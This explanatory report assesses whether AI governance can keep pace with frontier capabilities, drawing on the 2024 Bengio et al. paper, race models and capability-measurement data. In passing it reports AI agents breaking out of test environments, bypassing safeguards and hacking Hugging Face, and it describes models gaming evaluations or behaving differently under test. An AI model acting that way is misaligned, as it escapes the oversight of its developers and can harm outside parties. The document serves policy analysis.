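# Can governments prevent reckless AI development? How to assess the gap between AI capabilities, safety research and oversight

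## The claim that governance lags behind AI development

AI governance is the collection of laws, technical standards, company policies and public bodies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many people who work on it worry that it moves more slowly than the technology. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, is a prominent statement of that worry. The short policy paper is by 25 researchers, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author. Its central claim appears in the abstract: "Present governance initiatives lack the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness." Since then governments have passed laws, opened testing institutes and struck agreements with companies, and AI systems have become far more capable. The question is which parts of the 2024 claim still hold at the end of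 2026.

### The paper and its signatories

An earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had circulated since October 2023. It had 24 authors, and the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell joined them for *Science*. The group included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who had all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It also included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and several scholars of law and policy from China and Canada. Some authors had ties to industry. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023.

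The paper was the third prominent expert statement on AI in 2023. In March, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, hundreds of academics and company heads signed a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell told TIME that the paper differed from these because governments now accepted the risks were real and were asking what to do about them. The robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, who had signed neither of the earlier statements, signed the paper because its tone was more optimistic.

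The signatures carry some weight because they show that eminent people from rival countries could agree on a list of recommendations, but they are not a survey of the field. TIME noted that the recommendations broke no new ground and closely matched the most popular policies in a poll of experts that May. It described them as the consensus among policy researchers who were already concerned about extreme risks. According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the paper ran as a Policy Forum, which means that it is an argument with references and contains no new experiment, so each of its claims needs checking.

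### What the paper claimed

The authors wrote that people must take seriously the *possibility* that general-purpose AI systems will outperform humans in many critical domains within the current decade or the next. They noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, and that its successors were writing software four years later. They also thought companies had the money to enlarge their biggest training runs by a factor of up to roughly 1,000. Dividing the $113.8 billion in cash and marketable securities that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022 by the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 had cost gives about the same figure. Finally, they pointed to a feedback loop, since developers were already using AI to write code, collect data and design chips for the next generation of AI.

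They argued in the preprint that safety research was lagging. It received a small share of publications and money, and some of its unsolved problems do not go away as models improve, while others may get worse. A more capable model can better exploit weaknesses in its developers' tests, for example by giving false but convincing answers. Models also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they trained on, researchers struggle to understand their inner workings, and people sometimes discover new abilities only well after release. The preprint concluded that if someone had built an advanced autonomous system in 2023, nobody would have known how to make it safe or how to test properly whether it was.

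The claim about governance rests on incentives. A company that skips an expensive test gains time on its rivals, while society bears much of the harm if something goes wrong. The paper compares this with a manufacturer that saves money by releasing waste into a river. Medicines, finance and nuclear energy are all regulated to counter that temptation, but the preprint said AI had no comparable framework. The later *Science* version cites a US executive order, Chinese rules for generative AI services, the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It calls the response so far promising, but far too small for what might be coming.

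Their last, narrower claim was that existing initiatives barely addressed autonomous systems, meaning AI that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. One worry was that such a system could escape its operators. The other was that as autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and militaries may give them important roles and cut back on human checking for fear of falling behind competitors that have already done so. Humans can gradually lose control this way without any system seizing it.

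### What it asked of governments and companies

The demands describe what the authors thought was missing in 2023 and 2024, and some of it may have arrived since. Between them, the preprint and the summary in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) ask governments to:

- set up expert oversight bodies that can act fast, with far more money than almost any existing plan gave them
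- require developers to register frontier systems while they are still in development and to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers
- get access to advanced models before release, to test them for abilities such as copying themselves, breaking into computer systems or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible
- put the burden of proof on developers through "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, which aviation already uses
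- write safety requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and that relax if progress is slow
- hold developers legally accountable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

The authors wanted governments to be ready to take stronger measures for exceptionally capable future systems: licensing their development, restricting their autonomy in key roles in society, halting their development and deployment, and requiring security that would withstand hackers working for a state. Small and predictable models should be exempt from most of these measures.

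The paper called on major AI companies to spend a much larger share of their research budgets on safety and to publish "if-then commitments" until regulation was ready. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and says what safety measures it will take if one of its models has it. The paper said these commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny.

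Licensing drew the quickest objection. Some developers and commentators warned that it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", because the burden would fall only on the developers of the largest and most capable models. Russell added that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year. Bengio's reply seems stronger, though it overlooks smaller companies trying to reach the frontier, which would need a licence just as they became serious competitors. Russell's comparison is weaker because cafes are cheap to open, while the AI industry has a handful of firms and enormous fixed costs.

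### Terms

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The numbers it has learned are called parameters, or weights. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the boundary moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

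A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights using large amounts of data, and releases it by making it available to others. Before release, or without it, the developer may use the model itself, for instance to write its own software. This is called internal deployment, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a British parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. After release, the developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

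An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one that measured both capability and behaviour. Scale AI gave roughly 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The best models were about 67% accurate. In most cases, the models also answered questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

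Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for purposes such as fraud or cyberattacks. Reckless development means building, using or releasing an AI system while knowingly disregarding a serious and unjustified risk to others. A developer that sees an alarming test result, hides it and releases the model has been reckless even if no harm follows, while one that tests carefully and still misses a problem has not. An outsider can distinguish these cases only by finding out what the developer knew, which is one reason why registration, incident reports and whistleblowers are so important among the paper's demands.

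Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for more serious cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The broader definition can also cover brief episodes. The parliamentary committee mentions recent incidents in which AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Whether such an incident counts as loss of control under the broader definition depends on how quickly the operators could have stopped it.

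Safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm they can do. Security research is work to protect AI models from theft and tampering, and other systems from attacks that use AI. Experts often treat the two as one agenda. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a single chapter on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. Below, "safety research" includes security research unless the difference matters.

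### Mechanisms and institutions

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) says that current governance initiatives lack the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness. Mechanisms and institutions are easy to confuse. A mechanism is a rule or procedure that changes what a developer does, and an institution is a body with the mandate, staff and money to run that mechanism.

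Car safety has both mechanisms and an institution. In a comparison with AI, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The tests and standards are mechanisms because they change how carmakers build cars, and the agency is the institution that maintains them. Without the agency, nobody would check whether carmakers met the standards. The agency needs the standards too, because manufacturers would be free to ignore its crash reports without them.

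Three public bodies matter most for frontier models in the West. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and researches how to make them safer. It is not a regulator, and its work depends on developers cooperating voluntarily.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's testing body for frontier models. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and by late October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is called CAISI throughout the rest of this report.

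The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Developers that signed the Act's code of practice have committed to reporting serious incidents to the Office.

Governance mechanisms can also exist without an institution to oversee them. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House accord, a nonbinding agreement on AI safety. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

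### Which half is missing?

Some evidence suggests that institutions have grown faster than mechanisms. Qiao and colleagues rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Institutions and organisation was the most developed of their six areas. About two-thirds of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for coordinating agencies and for dedicated regulation. Only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. About one-fifth, or some five countries, had them for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment, which is the closest match to what the 2024 paper recommended.

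These figures come from a desk study of public documents, which can establish that an arrangement exists but provides much less evidence of whether it works. The study's categories also don't match the distinction between mechanisms and institutions exactly, because its institutions category includes laws and standards. Most of the 24 countries have no frontier developer to oversee, so an average across them may matter less than what happens in Washington, Brussels, London and Beijing.

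Bengio's overall view has not changed. In a February 2026 statement carried by AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he said that the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge". The parliamentary committee came to much the same view in November. Neither statement shows which parts of the original claim still hold, because some could be true without the others. Safety research could grow quickly and still lag behind capabilities. Governments could have built capable institutions but given them no binding rules to enforce. They could also have written rules that work well for chatbots but fit autonomous agents badly.

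The 2024 wording also includes the word "prevent", so a mechanism that lets a government fine a company after a disaster meets it only if the prospect of the fine changes what the company does beforehand.

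## Setting the standard: what preventive oversight must be able to do

Some developers take risks because they do not believe in the danger. A harder problem for regulators is a company whose leaders believe in it and would like to go slower, but cut corners because they expect a rival to do the same. Warnings will not change that company's behaviour much, so a standard for oversight has to begin with incentives.

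### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their game has four rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
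4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number μ measures how much skill matters. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so if capabilities range from 0 to 10, a team gains little by cutting back on them. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the outcome of the race depends largely on how reckless each team is.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

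Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

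s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose total safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

With two teams at maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity (e = 0.5), it falls to zero.

This outcome is bad for the teams too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which comes to 0.25 in the two-team example. If both teams chose total safety, each would get 0.5. But either team could then raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its precautions by a fifth, which would give its rival a reason to cut too. A rule that bound both teams would leave each of them better off.

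What the teams know about each other also matters. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the runner-up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (e). When the top two teams are almost equally capable, the leader takes almost no precautions. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

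The result about information is awkward for regulators, who need information to do their job. If a rule made companies publish how close they are to a breakthrough, their rivals could use that information to decide how hard to race. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would avoid this problem. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

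The model has a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Safety always slows a team down, so no team can attract customers by being careful or find a way to be safe that slows it less. All the teams feel the same enmity, each chooses its level of safety only once, and there is no regulator. Real companies release one AI system after another and earn money along the way. The percentages are therefore worthless as forecasts, but the model shows how people who all prefer caution can end up acting without it.

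Newer models drop some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed, from a full pause to the maximum. When the risk of catastrophe is high and the firms are tied, pausing is stable while their capabilities are only somewhat above the safe level, and racing is not stable. At intermediate risk, either can last. Faster progress in safety makes pausing easier to sustain. Yet in a version where the hazard rises linearly, racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI. More safety research would therefore help, but it might not end a race by itself.

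### When a penalty deters

A regulator can change these incentives by making recklessness expensive. If cutting corners brings a company a gain G, and the company expects to pay a penalty F with probability p, the penalty deters it only if

p × F > G.

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping three months of tests. If it thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will catch and punish it, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter it. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $5 billion. The chance depends on every step from detection to payment, so a regulator that detects half of all violations and wins half of its cases punishes only a quarter of violations and needs a penalty above $2 billion.

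The condition assumes that companies act rationally and can pay the fine. A start-up with $300 million in the bank cannot lose more than that, however large the fine. Penalties also tend to arrive years after the profit. The most serious difficulty is the size of G. A company that expects the winner to dominate the industry may think no realistic fine outweighs the gain. Regulators then need a way to remove the gain itself, for example by blocking the product.

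*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with a penalty of this kind, in which unsafe developers may be found out and then nobody uses their products. Suppose that two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, that precautions cost a company 10% of the market's value, and that a company without them moves 1.5 times as fast. If both take precautions, each earns 50 − 10 = 40% of the market's value. If only one does, the other earns 60% unless it is found out. Considering only this income, skipping precautions earns less on average than taking them once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

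It may take a much larger threat to stop developers from cutting corners once they have all started than to keep them from starting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careful developers earn 59 points each, while one that cuts corners alone earns 121.6 if nothing goes wrong. Staying careful is the better choice if cutting corners carries at least a 51.5% chance of losing everything. When both already cut corners, each earns 68 if nothing goes wrong, and one that turns careful alone earns 5.4, so turning careful is the better choice only if the chance of losing everything exceeds about 92%. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the difference between them is a reason to set rules before corner-cutting becomes normal.

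### Seven functions of preventive oversight

The following checklist, original to this report, combines the race model and the deterrence condition with the demands in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*. Nobody has validated it as a measuring instrument.

| Function | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit risk | Binding rules say how much risk is acceptable, and apply before release as well as after | Rules cover only some severe risks or only released models, or developers set their own limits | Governments offer only advice |
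| Get information | Developers must report frontier training, dangerous test results, internal deployment and incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers | Reports are voluntary, late or confined to released models | Officials know only what companies choose to publish |
| Verify | Outside experts have a right to inspect models, safeguards and records during development | Access depends on the developer's consent, or allows only a few tests before release | Nobody outside the company can check its claims |
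| Stop | Officials can halt training, internal deployment or release within days, and have used or rehearsed the power | The power is slow, untested or limited to products on the market | Officials can only persuade |
| Penalise | The expected penalty exceeds the likely gain, and a public body enforces it | Penalties exist but are too small, or nobody has enforced them | Recklessness carries no penalty |
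| Update the rules | Requirements tighten or relax within months as capabilities change | Officials review the rules on a fixed cycle of several years | Every change needs a new law |
| Reach across borders | Every country with a frontier developer applies comparable rules that others can check | Rules cover foreign companies only when they sell locally, or agreements are voluntary | A developer can escape the rules by moving |

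A statute can show that a power exists, while budgets, staff lists and records of past cases show whether anyone can use it. A new power that no one has yet exercised or rehearsed therefore counts as partial in the table.

Averaging the seven results would be a mistake. A regulator without information cannot find violations, which pushes p towards zero and makes even an enormous fine useless. Coverage also matters, because in the race model only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. If four frontier developers follow strict rules and a fifth does not, the fifth may well win.

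Verification requires access to a model during its development as well as after it. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," the *Science* paper by Bengio and others, calls for auditors to have access on site and to a model's inner workings from the start of development, and to be able to retrain the model for testing. It argues that they need this access because tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a hacking test may pass a slightly different one, or may succeed after someone gives it better tools. The paper therefore calls for large safety margins in any decision that relies on such tests.

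### What licensing achieves in other industries

Drug regulation shows how the functions can work together. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. It has to submit its plans before testing the drug on people, and the agency can halt a trial. FDA inspectors visit factories, including foreign ones that supply the American market. After approval, the company must pass on reports of serious side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval. Aviation authorities similarly certify aircraft designs and can ground a fleet, and nuclear regulators license a power plant before it runs.

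The history of races in other industries is also somewhat encouraging. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety: American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Customers could not easily judge safety, and other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the races ended when regulation made companies bear that cost themselves.

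Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious reputation and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these commercial results. That is plausible for Cruise, but a comparison of four companies (these three and Tesla) cannot settle it. Social media companies, by contrast, have faced much weaker pressure, they write, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

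Frontier AI is poorly suited to the kind of licensing used for drugs and aircraft. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, unlike a drug with a set dose and a stated use. An advanced AI system might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from decades of flights and accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Without such a record, a legal limit on the risk of catastrophe of, say, one in a million would rest largely on judgement.

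AI is also harder to contain. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. A reactor accident does most of its damage near the reactor, which gives the host country a strong reason to be careful, whereas a runaway hacking agent could do damage anywhere.

So a licence for each released model would not closely match what the FDA does. The comparison is more useful as an example of a regulator that has authority before a product reaches the market and keeps it afterwards. Licensing in these industries also puts the burden of proof on the company, which suits AI because the developer knows its own system best.

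### Prevention or resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this history but think prevention is the wrong aim for AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to reorganize their plants to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their view, most harm comes from how people use AI rather than from how developers build it, and the regulators of hospitals, banks and roads have time to deal with it.

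Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe from misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever tool the criminal used. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and keep working. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, they would help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find and fix their weaknesses.

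They also argue for waiting for evidence before restricting AI. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is greater than zero, and they include catastrophe from misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' or users' intentions. They do not think a government can justify restrictions by multiplying the probability of such a catastrophe by the harm it would cause, because forecasters' estimates of these risks often differ by orders of magnitude. In their view, a liberal state also should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would rather governments fund research, monitor how people use AI, and require incident reports, so that later decisions rest on better evidence.

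Acting early can also do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits on AI models to escalate in a similar way. Rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so a government trying to keep them scarce would have to restrict open-weight models next, and then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. If licensing left only a few companies in the market, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it.

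Industry may also capture the regulator. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues that if the six companies in the White House accord formed a body to regulate themselves, nobody would trust them to define safety, choose the measurements and pick the judges. Nguyen compares such a body with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. It has thousands of members, and its independent board includes directors who represent the public. A body of six companies would need outside members and a government overseer to earn similar trust.

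### Harm that cannot be undone

The main reply is that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. Bengio and colleagues argue in the *Science* paper that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. They point out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and say that for AI "decades could be too long".

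In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. AI companies are bolder still and can immediately use a new model to build the next one. This is a good objection to relying on slow adoption, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that made it.

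The group also rejects the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as an ordinary risk, yet forecasters disagree widely about it too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The group compares the demand for firmer evidence with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic too uncertain to plan for. It argues that uncertainty does not justify acting as though safety were certain. The group chose the COVID-19 example with hindsight, which it partly acknowledges by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, but its point about uncertainty does not depend on the example.

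One weakness of the argument from irreversibility is that it assumes a government can easily repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, as the US did with encryption. Governments do not always give up such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of state surveillance. Delay can also permanently harm patients if it holds up a model that would have helped find a treatment. The argument is therefore most convincing for harms on the scale of a pandemic or a lasting loss of control, and weak for ordinary fraud, where victims can often recover and better defences will do more good than licensing. Under a sensible standard, governments would use the power to stop development sparingly and invest in resilience in any case.

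The two camps disagree less about the rest of the checklist. In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three of the forecasters. All five wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build technical expertise. They also agreed that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if a company kept them secret. They therefore support getting and verifying information, and their main dispute is over limits on development.

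Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view further after OpenAI's agents got out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think defences against specific dangers matter most, and they have more faith in controlling AI agents than in perfecting the agents' goals. But they now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see corporate governance standards as a key way to pace frontier AI development.

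## Measuring how fast capabilities outrun rulemaking

A lift regulator can review its rules every five years and miss very little. Whether an AI regulator can do the same depends on how fast models improve and how long governments take to turn a proposal into an enforceable duty. Popular charts make the pace of improvement look easier to measure than it is.

### The length of task an AI can complete

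The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed describing a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

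1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
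4. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%.

For example, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every piece of office work that takes a person two hours. The human testers know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers.

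The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and has grown faster since. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for the 80% horizon, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

METR has had trouble keeping up with AI capabilities. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new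 tasks as much longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

### Hacking, combined benchmarks and a test that lasted eight months

AISI measures hacking in a similar way. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time for the rest. It allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so that it can compare older models with newer ones. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

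Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find the model's limit. Without a cap on tokens, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version completed a simulated attack on an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Developers can evidently improve a model a good deal between releases, and a rule that requires tests only at release would leave those improvements untested.

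The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model together, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Developers can most easily train models on tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of task may not have seen the same acceleration.

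Some tests do not last long enough to show a trend. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, places a model in small game-like worlds where it has to work out the rules without instructions. Humans could solve every world at launch, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A legislator who had picked this test in March as a distant warning sign would have had about eight months' notice.

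### How long a rule takes

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposed US federal law, contains an 18-month delay, which does not include the time Congress needs to pass the bill. During that delay, the time horizon would grow about 6-fold at the old doubling time of seven months, about 23-fold at four months, and about 20-fold at AISI's estimate of 4.2 months. At AISI's estimate, if models could complete three-hour tasks at the start of the delay, their successors could complete 60-hour tasks by the end, which is a week and a half of full-time work.

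The table applies the same formula to three rules that governments have made. The last two columns show how much the horizon would grow if a new rule took as long.

| Rule | Start | Finish | Months | Growth at d = 7 | Growth at d = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | Draft published, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| California's SB 53, on frontier developers | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 | 3 times | 7 times |
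| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 51 | 156 times | about 4,500 times |
| EU AI Act, power to fine those models' developers | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Power begins, August 2026 | 63 | 512 times | about 33,000 times |

The formula's largest results are useless as forecasts. A 33,000-fold increase would turn a three-hour horizon into about 50 years of one person's work, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or how to test for such a long horizon. The formula is more useful for delays of a year or two.

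The result also depends on the starting date. California took 23 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and growth at d = 4.2 is then about 45-fold. The EU's 51 months, by contrast, include a long period when nobody was working on specific rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission's 2021 draft had none and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

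China was quickest because a regulator there can issue such measures without a vote in a legislature. This saves time but gives outsiders less opportunity to find mistakes. The comparison suggests that Western rulemaking is slow partly because of the procedure chosen, and that a legislature could speed it up by giving a regulator the power to write detailed rules.

### How sure is the doubling time?

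Small errors in d matter because it is in the exponent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR normally treats those times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, a 10% error either way means that the horizon would grow by a factor of between 15 and 27 in 18 months. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could still bias the results, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

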